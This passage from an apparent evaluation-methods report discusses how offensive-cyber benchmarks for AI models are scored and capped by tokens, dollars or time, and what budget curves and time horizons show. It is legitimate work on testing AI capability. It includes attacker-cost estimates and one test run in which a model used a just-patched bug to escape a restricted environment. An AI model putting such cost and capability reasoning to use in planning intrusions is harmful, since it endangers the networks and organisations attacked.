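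Another, more basic reason to expect poor predictions is that the features Irregular uses describe how hard a search should be on average, and a single bug can make that average irrelevant. A program with weak defenses may contain no usable flaw, in which case a challenge rated Easy is impossible. There may also be a simple mistake that everyone has missed in a program with strong defenses and a good reputation. Even experts who know the bug can misjudge how hard it is to exploit. Lee and Brumley report that Mythos completed an attack that Lee and another specialist had discussed and dismissed as too complex to work reliably.

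Irregular describes a model's capability as the highest level of difficulty it can reach. By that definition Sol and Astra are equal, since both solved some Hard challenges and no Elite ones. But Astra solved two and a half times as many challenges overall, so the total is more useful here than the highest band. Irregular advises reading results across the whole set, because any single challenge may be rated wrongly. It could also re-rate challenges after seeing the results, but the new ratings would then need testing on models that hadn't influenced them.

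Difficulty also changes with time. Irregular therefore records a snapshot, a dated version of all the challenges, systems and scoring rules. It compares models only if they ran on the same snapshot at about the same time, because news of a flaw can make an unchanged system easier to break into. For example, Irregular asked GPT-5.6 Sol to get code running outside a restricted environment, as a test of finding unknown flaws. In one run, the model noticed that the software's developers had fixed a bug 55 minutes before the run began, worked out that the installed version still had it, and used it to solve the challenge.

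The challenge set has also grown. Irregular first reported that Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges (10%), and later reported 34 of 226. Comparing Astra's 86 with Sol's earlier 19 would overstate the progress between the two models.

### All or nothing, or partial credit

A flag confirms that an attack worked from beginning to end, which is useful because many attacks are worthless until the last step succeeds. But all-or-nothing scoring gives a zero both to a model that never found the flaw and to one that was a single command away. The difference matters for judging risk, because a person with some skill could finish what the second model started.

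Partial credit requires someone to decide which steps count. Zhang and colleagues could write subtasks because they knew the solutions. Lee and Brumley could define their tiers because attacks on browser engines tend to follow a similar sequence. FrontierCyber's challenges have no known solution, so Irregular places tripwires in the systems to detect progress. For example, a phone's browser shouldn't be able to find out which other apps are installed. Irregular installs an app with a unique name, and if that name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably got past one of the browser's protections. Human experts, helped by a scoring model, then judge how much credit the partial result deserves, which takes more work and leaves more room for disagreement than checking whether a submitted flag matches the correct one.

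Adding the steps into a single score can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In ExploitBench, 9 of the 16 achievements come before the model has got past the engine's sandbox, so a model could score 56% on a simple average without posing much of a threat to the rest of the computer. ExploitBench avoids this by reporting each tier separately. Partial credit is most useful when reported this way, alongside the number of complete successes.

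### When a set stops separating models

A challenge helps to rank two models only if one does better on it than the other. Suppose a test has 40 challenges, of which both models solve the same 34 and neither solves another four. Both will score between 85% and 90%, and their ranking will depend on the other two challenges.

Testers call a set of challenges saturated once the best models solve nearly all of it, which can happen quickly. When CyberGym appeared in June 2025, the best single model scored 17.9%. According to depthfirst, Mythos reached 83.1% in April 2026, and several companies now claim more than 90%. Testers can still use a saturated set to check whether a new model has caught up with the leaders.

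Reporting each difficulty level separately keeps a set of challenges useful for longer. The Decoder reports that every leading model has solved all of the UK AI Security Institute's basic tasks since at least February 2026, and that GPT-5.5 reached 99% at the Practitioner level. At the Expert level, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%, Mythos Preview 68.6%, GPT-5.4 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 48.6%. The top two scores are too close to rank those models, but the other two are clearly lower. A single average that included the easier tasks would have shrunk these gaps.

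A set that is too hard can also hide progress. *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that models scored close to zero on Irregular's own hard-rated tasks until the middle of 2025, then about 60% by late fall. Models may well have been improving earlier, and partial credit might have shown it.

Testers who use real bugs may not know the highest possible score. OpenAI built a second version of ExploitBench from 20 V8 bugs dating from June to August 2026, partly because models could have learned about older bugs in training. Astra, which had a perfect score on the original, scored 39.0%. OpenAI warns that some of the new bugs may not allow a complete attack. If only half of them do, Astra's score is close to 80% of the maximum. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%, which OpenAI attributes to the 300-turn cap. With looser limits and similar settings, Sol scored 11.5%. Compared with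 that result, Astra's score would be a little over three times as high, rather than about seven times.

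## Should models get equal dollars, equal tokens or equal time?

GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the newer browser bugs roughly doubled when OpenAI loosened the limits. The 300-turn cap had been the same for every model, but models can use very different amounts of money, text and time in 300 turns. A tester can set several caps at once, as Rahjerdi did with $10 and two hours, but can't equalize every resource. Equalizing one gives some models more of the others, which can change the ranking.

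### How the cost of a run adds up

Providers charge different prices for fresh input, cached input and output, the three kinds of tokens in the Tea Time table. The cost of a run is therefore:

`cost = sum over all turns of (fresh input × its price + cached input × its price + output × its price)`

Suppose a run lasts 100 turns and each turn adds 2,000 tokens to the conversation. The model reads 2,000 tokens on the first turn, 4,000 on the second and 200,000 on the last, for a total of 10.1 million. At an assumed price of $5 per million, that input costs $50.50. But only 200,000 of those tokens are new. If the provider charges a cached rate of $0.50 per million for the other 9.9 million, the input costs $5.95, with $1.00 for new tokens and $4.95 for cached ones. If the model writes 500 of the 2,000 tokens each turn and the provider charges $25 per million for output, the output adds $1.25.

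Caching also affects how many turns a dollar cap covers. At these input prices, and ignoring the cost of output, a $2.10 cap covers 20 turns without caching and 56 with it.

The model has no control over how much the provider caches. Kassianik and colleagues used OpenRouter for models that didn't come from OpenAI or Anthropic, with one main provider and two backups for each. They report that the share of input that missed the cache varied from run to run. Switching to a backup would probably lose the cached history. On turn 50 of the example, sending the whole conversation at full price would use 50 cents of a $2.10 budget instead of about 6 cents.

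### What each cap leaves unequal

| Cap | What every model gets | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Dollars | The same spending limit, at the prices the tester used | Price per token, discounts, caching, later price cuts |
| Tokens | The same count of text read and written | How a model splits text into tokens, hidden reasoning, whether cached tokens count, computing power per token |
| Turns | The same number of replies | How much the model thinks and does in each reply |
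| Hours | The same time on the clock | The provider's speed, queues and outages |

An equal token budget can cover different amounts of text for different models, because each developer has its own tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. The same file can be 1,000 tokens for one model and 1,200 for another. Many models also write out their reasoning before they reply, and a provider may charge for this text without showing it. A harness that counted only the visible replies would give these models a bigger allowance than the stated cap.

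How cached tokens are counted usually matters more than either of these. If we ignore output and compaction, a cap of 2.5 million tokens in the example above lasts 49 turns when every reread token counts in full, 148 turns when each cached token counts as a tenth of a token (as in *Agent in a Bottle*), and 1,250 turns when cached tokens don't count. Two testers could therefore state the same cap but give their models budgets that differ by a factor of 25.

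Turn caps favor models that do a lot in each turn. Kassianik and colleagues found that on Cybench, GPT-5.5 averaged about 21 tool calls per run and DeepSeek V4 Flash about 145. The average run cost nearly the same for both models, at 36 cents for GPT-5.5 and 42 cents for V4 Flash. A cap of 50 turns would probably have stopped many of V4 Flash's runs while hardly affecting GPT-5.5.

A time limit can separate two models that would otherwise tie. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called Zero Energy with strong defenses and no planted way in. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models succeeded in every completed run with their cyber safeguards off. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives medians of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for the older GPT-6 Astra.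 Under a 24-hour limit, GPT-6.2 Astra would have succeeded in at least half of its runs, while GPT-6 Astra would have failed at least half. A $200 limit would have had much the same effect.

Clock time also includes delays that have nothing to do with the model. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur reports that GPT-6 Astra's record is 11 out of 11 rather than 12 out of 12 because an unrelated infrastructure problem cut one run short. That problem was obvious because it ended the run. If a provider were slow for three hours instead, the run would continue with less time left, and the log might show only that it had reached the time limit.

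Results from Vals, a company that evaluates AI models, show how much these measures can differ. In a test where models reproduce and patch software bugs, the six models below scored within one percentage point of each other. The last two columns assume that Vals reports token counts in millions and times per task.

| Model | Score | Cost | Tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 73.69% | $0.11 | 6.72 million | 13m 50s |
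| GPT-5.6 Luna | 73.63% | $0.40 | 10.21 million | 16m 15s |
| Daybreak Blue | 72.98% | $3.97 | 3.90 million | 11m 50s |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 72.86% | $0.09 | 3.73 million | 27m 41s |
| Muse Spark 1.3 Max | 72.74% | $3.34 | 18.05 million | 16m 18s |
| Inkling 2 Small | 72.74% | $1.27 | 38.42 million | 24m 15s |

Daybreak Blue, a model that OpenAI offers for security work, was the most expensive of the six but also the fastest, and it used the second-fewest tokens. MiMo was the cheapest and the slowest. The six are about equally good at the task, but a tight dollar cap would disadvantage Daybreak Blue most, a tight token cap Inkling, and a tight time cap MiMo.

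### Per run, per challenge or in total

Evaluators also have to decide what a cap covers. Kassianik and colleagues applied their $2.10 cap to each run, so a model could spend up to $6.30 on a challenge over three runs. Unspent money from an easy challenge didn't carry over to a hard one. Across the whole test, GPT-5.5 spent $42.47 and Claude Opus 4.8 spent $94.58.

If the cap were $6.30 per challenge instead, a harness could start new runs until the money ran out. At their average costs per run, V4 Flash would get about 15 attempts and Opus 4.8 about seven. This rule would favor cheap models whose results vary a lot between attempts. It would do little for a model that makes the same mistake every time, as MiniMax M2.7 did on the book-review app.

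A total cap shared by all the models also makes the order of testing matter. Rahjerdi's overall limit of $1,500 left some models with far fewer runs than others. If each model has its own total, the order of the challenges matters instead, because a model that uses most of its budget on the first few may never attempt the last. Human contestants also have to choose where to spend their time, so a total cap for each model would test planning as well as hacking, provided the model knew its budget.

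### Equal tokens: open and closed models

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compared open-weight and closed models using equal token budgets. It found that the open-weight models trailed by four to seven months, a shorter lag than for most of 2025. The two open-weight models were DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

The first half of the comparison used 70 tasks, each testing a specific skill. Every model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months earlier. V4 Pro was about level with Opus 4.5. AISI also gave models 50 million tokens per task on its full set of 96 tasks, and each open model still matched the same closed ones, which is good evidence that the smaller cap didn't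 cause the result.

The second half used cyber ranges, simulated networks where an attack takes many linked steps. On "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier, and kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 before stalling. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the leaders in hacking even when it came out. V4 Pro therefore lagged by more than seven months on this range, so the headline figure describes GLM-5.2 better than it does V4 Pro.

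AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks the skill for the next step or loses track of what it's doing in such a long task. AISI didn't tune its setup to the open models, so it may slightly underestimate them.

The same token budget costs very different amounts depending on the model. A full range run cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. The $85 works out at 85 cents per million tokens, which is close to the 59-cent average in the cached example above and far below the $5 per million for fresh input. This suggests that AISI counts cached tokens towards its cap.

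AISI also compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time:

| Pair | Full range run | Task that both always solved |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | $85 and $1.19 (71 times) | $12.50 and $0.28 (45 times) |
| Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $85 and $46 (1.8 times) | $15.17 and $6.12 (2.5 times) |

V4 Pro's cost advantage is smaller per solved task than per token, probably because it used more tokens than Opus 4.5 to reach the same answer. GLM-5.2 seems to have used fewer than Opus 4.6. These inferences are rough, since the mix of fresh, cached and output tokens may differ between a long run on a range and a short task. The last column also covers only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, and the cost difference could be larger or smaller on harder tasks.

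Equal dollars would change the narrow-task result. V4 Pro and Opus 4.5 were about level with equal tokens, so V4 Pro would almost certainly win if Opus 4.5 could spend only as much money as V4 Pro did. The effect on the range is harder to predict. One Opus 4.5 run costs as much as 71 V4 Pro runs, but if V4 Pro always stalls in the same place, 71 runs may get no further than one.

The lag was also measured at only one point in time. NIST, the US standards agency, later reported that Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 still didn't exploit any of the 41 bugs to run code of its choice, while the most capable models did so for an average of 20.

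### Similar scores at a tenth of the price

In November 2026, Vals compared GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, an OpenAI model that only approved partners can use, with a DeepSeek model that anyone can download. The Romanian news agency Mediafax, citing a WIRED report, says the models attacked two simulated company networks. They had to break into a company through its public website in one, and break into one company to reach a second in the other. The OpenAI model completed about 81% of the objectives and the DeepSeek model 73%. An attempt cost $17 to $46 with the OpenAI model and $2 to $3 with DeepSeek.

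These percentages are averages over the two networks, according to The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*, a Russian news report. On the harder network, the OpenAI model completed 27 of 31 objectives (87%) and DeepSeek completed 21 (68%). If both networks count equally, DeepSeek must have scored about 78% on the easier one and the OpenAI model about 75%. Mediafax also reports that DeepSeek did slightly better on some tests. So DeepSeek was roughly level on the simpler attack and well behind on the longer one, much as V4 Pro was in AISI's tests.

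The prices show what each attempt cost, but not what either model could do with a fixed amount of money. One OpenAI attempt cost as much as five to 23 DeepSeek attempts. An attacker who needed only one attempt to work might prefer DeepSeek even for the harder network, if DeepSeek doesn't fail the same way every time. Vals covers only two networks, so it can't show how often that would be true.

### Costs outside the total

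A dollar figure is only as complete as the list of things the tester paid for. A Security, an Israeli company that sells AI security testing, published a comparison on November 23, 2026. Its system uses four agents to exploit possible weaknesses in web applications, and the company tried different models inside it. The applications were new, with 14 planted vulnerabilities in each test environment. Infosecurity Magazine reports these results, among others:

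| Model | Vulnerabilities found per run | Cost per confirmed finding |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 93% | $0.81 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86% | $9.54 |
| GLM 5.3 | 86% | $10.49 |

GPT-5.6 Sol was the most expensive of the closed models at $31.85 per finding, 39 times as much as DeepSeek. But these costs cover only the four exploitation agents, not finding possible weaknesses, using a browser, writing reports or calling other models for advice. If those tasks added a hypothetical $5 per finding for every model, DeepSeek would cost $5.81 and Sol $36.85, and the ratio would fall to about six. Adding the same cost to every model always shrinks the ratio, especially when one model is very cheap.

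A Security also calculated costs differently across models, using official token prices for GLM 5.3 and actual spending for the others. That alone could explain the small difference between GLM's $10.49 and Gemini's $9.54. DeepSeek cost so much less that it would probably be cheapest under either method, though A Security had switched it to a different provider after earlier runs relied heavily on backups.

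Other security companies also publish very low total costs. In *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is Now Our Best Hacking Model*, Tsarimi (2026) reports that the model broke into all 11 vulnerable targets in a test by his company, Enclave, for $4.65, or about 42 cents each. That total is for "accepted runs", so it leaves out the cost of any runs Enclave rejected.

Kassianik and colleagues state that their Cybench figures count only the model's tokens. They treated shell commands and Python as free, and left out the servers that ran the tests and the time people spent reviewing results. Leaving out the servers makes little difference to a ranking if every model uses the same ones for about the same time, but a model that runs seven times as many commands probably uses them for longer.

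### Is the list price the right price?

Anyone can run an open-weight model on their own machines and pay for hardware by the hour instead of paying for tokens. Suppose a server costs $20 an hour to rent and can serve 40 agents at once. Each agent then costs 50 cents an hour when all 40 are running, but $20 an hour if it runs alone. The Geek's report says that open-weight models usually cost less because people can run them on their own hardware, but this is true only if they keep the hardware busy or already own it.

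For an occasional user, a commercial provider's list price is a reasonable estimate of cost, because the provider shares its servers among many customers. But different providers may list different prices for the same model. AISI calculated its costs from DeepSeek and Z.ai's advertised prices, but it ran the models through other providers and notes that real costs may vary. Kassianik and colleagues used the average price of the three providers they chose for each model.

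The choice of provider may explain much of DeepSeek V4 Pro's poor result on Cybench. In Rahjerdi's test, a V4 Pro run cost about one thirty-fifth as much as a GPT-5.5 run. But in the study by Kassianik and colleagues, V4 Pro was more expensive, averaging 57 cents per run compared with 36 cents for GPT-5.5, though both made about 21 tool calls per run. Longer reasoning, poor caching or the averaged prices could each have contributed to this reversal, but the published totals don't show how much each one did.

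V4 Pro's runs cost 57 cents on average, so many probably hit their 75-cent cap. At the average price of AISI's range runs, 75 cents would have bought 63 million tokens, 25 times what AISI allowed per attempt on its narrow tasks. It would buy fewer tokens in shorter runs, where the model rereads less. This is another reason to think V4 Pro's 43.9% on Cybench understates its skill.

### When prices change

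A dollar cap also makes scores from different years hard to compare, because prices change. If the provider in the 100-turn example halved its prices, the $2.10 cap would pay for 82 turns instead of 56, and the same model might score higher. A chart of success at $2.10 over several years would be useful for tracking what that sum can buy, but it wouldn't separate gains in skill from price cuts.

Testers can partly correct for this by publishing the fresh, cached and output tokens for every turn, along with the prices and the date, so that anyone can recalculate the cost. If prices have risen, a run counts as failed once it passes the cap at the new prices. If prices have fallen, the logs don't show what a model would have done after hitting the cap. A tester who expects prices to fall should therefore set a higher cap than the one they plan to report and work out the results for lower caps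 afterwards.

### Choosing a cap

To measure skill, testers should give every model a generous token budget and check whether a larger one changes the result, as AISI did when it moved from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. Dollar caps are a poor choice here because they make a model's score depend partly on its provider's prices. Turn and time caps are useful mainly for stopping stuck runs, and should be loose enough that they seldom end a promising one.

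To measure a trend, testers have to keep the cap the same from year to year and count cached tokens the same way. On The Last Ones, the UK AI Security Institute found that the average number of steps completed within 10 million tokens rose from 1.7 for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o to 9.8 for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Because the cap was set in tokens, price cuts can't have caused any of that increase.

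Dollars are the best unit for judging what an attacker could do, as long as the total includes failed attempts and everything else the attack needs. The cap should cover all attempts on a target combined, since an attacker can try again. Price matters more to some attackers than others. For a government agency trying to get into one particular network, the difference between $168 and $429 is trivial, and the 27-hour gap between the two Astra models' median times may matter more. A criminal group trying 10,000 companies would pay $20,000 to $30,000 at Vals's DeepSeek prices and $170,000 to $460,000 at its OpenAI prices, if real networks cost about as much to attack as the simulated ones.

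## How does the success rate change as the budget grows?

After choosing a unit for the cap, a tester still has to decide how large the cap should be. Instead of settling on one amount, the tester can report the success rate at every cap up to the largest one tried. Plotting the success rate against the cap gives a budget curve. The curve takes no more runs than a single score, because each long run also shows what a shorter one would have achieved.

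### Many caps from one set of runs

Suppose two models each make ten runs with a $2 cap, and the harness records how much each run had cost when the model found the flag. Model A finds the flag in six runs, at $0.10, $0.20, $0.30, $0.40, $0.50 and $0.60. Its other four runs end before they reach $1 because the agent uses up its tries on wrong answers. Model B finds the flag in eight runs, at $0.30, $0.70, $0.90, $1.20, $1.40, $1.60, $1.80 and $1.90. Its other two runs are still going when they reach the cap.

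To get the success rate at a $1 cap, the tester counts the runs that found the flag for $1 or less, which is six for A and three for B. The same count works for any cap up to $2:

| Cap | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 50% | 10% |
| $1.00 | 60% | 30% |
| $1.50 | 60% | 50% |
| $2.00 | 60% | 80% |

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, use the same rule with tokens in place of dollars. For N runs, the curve is:

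`S(x) = (1/N) × sum over all runs of (1 if the run found the flag for x or less, otherwise 0)`

The two curves cross between $1.50, where A is ahead, and $2, where B is ahead. If a tester published results at only one of these caps, the choice of cap would determine which looked better.

Which model does better may also depend on whether the budget is set in dollars or tool calls. On Cybench, DeepSeek V4 Flash beat Claude Opus 4.8 at both $0.80 and $2.10. But when Kassianik and colleagues plotted success against the number of tool calls, most models had nearly stopped improving by about 50 calls, long before V4 Flash did. Opus might well have come out ahead under a low cap on calls.

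### Unfinished runs

Model A's four unsuccessful runs would have failed even with a higher budget cap. Model B's last two runs are unfinished, so with a higher cap its success rate might have ended anywhere between 80% and 100%.

The success rate counts a run stopped by the cap as zero, the same as a run that ended without finding the flag. That is correct for measuring how often a model succeeds within $2, but not for measuring whether it can solve the challenge at all. A $1 cap would have stopped seven of B's ten runs, five of which went on to find the flag. Testers should therefore report how many runs hit the cap alongside the success rate.

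Unfinished runs also limit the curve, because logs from a $2 run can give the result at $1 but not at $3. When Kassianik and colleagues rescored their Cybench runs at $0.80, DeepSeek V4 Pro's score didn't change. Its runs had been capped at $0.75, so there was almost no spending above $0.80 to exclude, and they warn against concluding that the model wouldn't benefit from a larger budget.

### The agent must not know its budget

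Counting a $2 run as a $1 run assumes that the agent spends its first dollar the same way under either cap. An agent that knew it had only $1 might have tried the quickest attack first or skipped some checks. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, makes the general point that this shortcut works only if a run depends on what has already happened and not on what the agent expects to come. The Cybench runs by Kassianik and colleagues met this condition, but the runs in *Agent in a Bottle* did not, because agents could check their budget. A curve for *Agent in a Bottle* would therefore require a new set of runs for each cap.

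METR would ideally tell both people and agents their budget and how they will be scored. It reasons that a person plans differently for a day's work than for a week's, and that an agent that can't plan for its budget may do worse than it could. METR says nobody knows how much difference this makes. If it matters, a curve from agents that didn't know their budget probably understates their success at low caps, where pacing would help most.

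Besides costing more, separate runs at each cap can make the success rate appear to fall by chance as the budget grows. When Kassianik and colleagues doubled V4 Flash's cap on their Splunk exercise, its points rose slightly but its share of correct answers fell from 82.8% to 81.7%. The drop was most likely chance, since a larger budget presumably didn't make the model worse. A curve taken from one set of runs can't fall, because a run that finds the flag for $1 also counts as a success at $2.

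### The AISI and Irregular study

AISI and Irregular wanted to know whether the usual budget caps were too low to show what models could do. Until late 2025 there was little reason to think so, because models tended to lose track of their work or fail to recover from mistakes. Longer runs mostly cost more without succeeding more often.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, compares models released before November 2025 with models released during that month. AISI and Irregular each used a selection of their own private tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both used a form of compaction to keep long runs going.

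Newer models gained more from larger budgets than older ones did, and could benefit from 10 to 50 times the budget that testers usually allow. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so those tasks would have looked impossible in a test that stopped at 10 million.

On AISI's tasks, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. As a formula, with `g` as the gain per doubling and `x0` as any starting budget:

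`success at x = success at x0 + g × log2(x / x0)`

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. The budget doubles 4.6 times between those figures, so the success rate rises by about 5.4 percentage points per doubling. At the same rate, reaching 40% would take about 180 million tokens. The pattern must end by the time the success rate reaches 100%, but until then each gain of the same size takes more additional tokens than the last.

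Single runs were still fairly cheap. AISI's averaged around $10 at the 50-million-token limit, and all cost less than $60. Irregular's averages ranged from under $1 on easier challenges to $20 on medium and most hard ones, with a few approaching $100. A full test costs more because it needs many tasks and several attempts at each. Five attempts at 70 tasks would cost about $3,500 per model at AISI's average.

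AISI lists three limitations. The study covers only hacking, and METR's results suggest that some software engineering tasks may not respond the same way to a larger budget. AISI can't say exactly how much of the gain came from the models and how much from the harness, although the newer models gained more with the same type of harness. There were enough runs to show that success rises with budget, but not enough to measure each success rate precisely.

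McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, later studied why the curves rise. They used existing results for ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with five attempts at each task and the same limit of 50 million tokens. Newer models solved more of the tasks at least twice, so luck is an unlikely explanation. They also succeeded more consistently on the tasks they could solve, and wrote fewer tokens. A test with a small budget can miss much of the increase in tasks solved, because the tasks that only newer models can solve tend to be hard.

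### What a cap does to time horizons

Testers estimate a time horizon by fitting a smooth curve to a model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths, then finding the length at which the curve crosses a 50% or 80% success rate.

Longer tasks need more tokens, so a token cap cuts them off first. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour and billions for one that takes a week. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, a model may therefore fail tasks that take a person a few hours simply because it runs out of tokens.

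Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, found that raising the token budget had a large effect. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Lyptus used 291 tasks and worked with ten professional security experts. At a 50% success rate, GPT-5.3 Codex had a time horizon of 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens and 10.5 hours with 10 million. Lyptus also estimated that time horizons had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, but said the increase at 10 million tokens suggested that this still underestimated the pace.

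AISI's July figures, for an 80% success rate, show a similar effect:

| Tester | Model | With the smaller cap | With the larger cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyptus | GPT-5.3 Codex | 3.1 hours (2 million tokens) | 10.5 hours (10 million) |
| AISI | One recent model | About 40 minutes (2.5 million) | About 4 hours (50 million) |
| AISI | The leading models | About 2 hours (2.5 million) | About 14 hours (50 million) |

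Part of the jump in the Lyptus result may come from second tries rather than extra tokens. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an online summary of the study, says that Lyptus reran the tasks GPT-5.3 Codex had failed with 10 million tokens, so those tasks got a second try as well as a bigger budget. If a model has a 50% chance on a task and its attempts are independent, a second try raises its chance to 75% even at the same budget per try. The 50% mark would then move out to tasks that the model solves only 29% of the time in one try. A fairer test would resume the unfinished runs where they stopped, or give every task a fresh run at the higher cap.

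A very small cap can make a horizon almost meaningless. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) allowed 15 or 25 tool calls on capture-the-flag challenges and found that the best models had a 50% horizon of six minutes. Peters estimated that horizons were doubling about every five months. GPT-5.3 Codex came out about eight months after the newest model he tested, so at that rate its horizon would be about 18 minutes, not 3.1 hours. Faster progress may explain some of the gap, but so may the tool-call cap, which Peters lists as a limitation. He also based his task lengths partly on first solve times, which are shorter than the time a typical expert would need.

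AISI keeps its cap of 2.5 million tokens for comparability, but also because without it "success rates are so high that time horizons become impossible to calculate," as *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explained in May 2026. A tester can find the task length at which a model starts to fail only if the model fails some tasks. AISI had just six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest took 12 hours. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt even with the cap. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt with the cap, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the cap.

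AISI's later figure of 14 hours is a rough estimate. It is longer than any task in the suite in May, so unless AISI has since added longer ones, it comes from extending the fitted curve past the last data point. It still suggests that the leading models can do much longer tasks than the 2.5-million-token score implies.

The cap also affects how fast models seem to improve, because a low cap limits newer models more than older ones. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. A horizon that doubled every 4.7 months at the lower cap would double about every three months at the higher one.

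### Low caps and high caps

A low cap lets a tester do more runs for the same money, which makes the results less dependent on luck. It also keeps new results comparable with old ones. If a tester gave an old model 2.5 million tokens in 2024, nobody can tell from the logs what it would have done with 50 million, and the model may no longer be available to test again. Peters had to leave out GPT-4 and early Gemini and Claude models for this reason. A low cap can also still separate the leading models on a test that has become too easy for them, as AISI's has.

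Risk assessment needs a high cap because an attacker may outspend the tester. In AISI's example, the same model has a success rate of 5% or 30% depending on the cap, and a safety threshold could easily fall between the two. AISI also reports that no model completed The Last Ones, its 32-step simulated attack, with fewer than 30 million tokens. On Zero Energy, its hardened network, the median run cost at least $168, so a test capped at $2.10 would not have detected any capability there.

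Attempts with high token caps can cost less than they appear to. According to *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*, one estimate put a single 100-million-token attempt by Mythos Preview at $12,500. That estimate is too high because it prices every token at the model's output rate of $125 per million, while most tokens in a long run are input, which costs $25 per million or less.

A tester who can do long runs can set a high cap, publish the whole curve of success rate against budget, and use the score at a lower cap on that curve for comparison with earlier years. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting results over a range of budgets and comparing generations of models over the same range.

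A large budget can be split into several short runs. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving a challenge within 1 million tokens and a 60% chance within 10 million. Ten runs of 1 million tokens use up to 10 million tokens in total, and if they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. But if the challenge always takes more than 1 million tokens to solve, the ten short runs would all fail.

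McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with several short ones on TerminalBench, a set of tasks that agents do by typing commands, much as in a capture-the-flag test. With a total of 10 million tokens, one long run succeeded 65.7% of the time on average, while ten short runs produced at least one success 72.0% of the time. Below about 5 million tokens, one long run was better. Newer models gained less from splitting the budget, and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse. The researchers didn't try this on the capture-the-flag tasks, so a budget curve for one long run may understate how often an attacker could succeed with the same number of tokens by starting over.

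### Was the cap high enough?

If the curve is still rising where it ends, the final score is a lower bound. McFadyen and colleagues measure this by comparing success at the cap with success at half the cap:

`slope = (success at cap − success at half the cap) / log10(2)`

The slope is the number of percentage points that a tenfold increase in budget would add if the curve kept rising at the same rate. For example, a model that goes from 60% at 25 million tokens to 63% at 50 million has a slope of about 10. The researchers call growth weak when the slope is below 1. On the 71 capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models had slopes above 1 at 50 million tokens.

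A slope of 1 is a very low bar for counting a model as still rising, because two late solves can be enough to pass it. Five attempts at each of 71 tasks make 355 runs, so one extra success adds 0.28 percentage points to the success rate. One solve between 25 and 50 million tokens gives a slope of 0.94, and two give 1.87. The size of the slope is more informative than whether it passes 1, and testers should also report how many solves produced it.

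Kassianik and colleagues found a large slope for Claude Opus 4.8 on Cybench. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 74.4% as the budget grew from $0.80 to $2.10, which is about 45 points per tenfold increase in budget. At the bottom of the researchers' 95% range, the slope would still be about 25. GPT-5.5 rose from 91.5% to 94.0% over the same budgets, a slope of about 6. So $2.10 was enough to measure GPT-5.5 but not Opus. GPT-5.5's lead shrank from 36 points to 20, and a higher cap would probably have narrowed it further, because GPT-5.5 had only 6 points left to gain.

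A flat curve is harder to interpret because it can have several causes. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview both leveled off before 100 million tokens, Sonnet because it was stuck and Mythos because it had already completed most of the steps. A curve can also flatten because the harness has a separate limit on turns or time, or handles long conversations badly.

The number of unfinished runs helps tell these cases apart. If most failed runs ended before the cap, as Model A's did, more budget won't help unless the agent also gets more tries. If most hit the cap and the curve is still flat, the agent is probably repeating itself, like the open model in the government institutes' joint exercise that kept restating a failed plan. Raising the cap is still worth trying on at least a few of the unfinished runs, because some challenges take a long time before the agent makes visible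 progress.

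## What does cost per solve measure?

Cost per solve is the cost of all runs divided by the number of successful ones, so it combines the success rate with the price of a run. A budget curve gives the chance that one run succeeds, but someone who can pay for many runs also needs to know the average cost of a success. A model that succeeds in 2% of its runs is nearly useless to someone who can afford only one, but 200 runs give a 98% chance of at least one success.

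### Irregular's proposal

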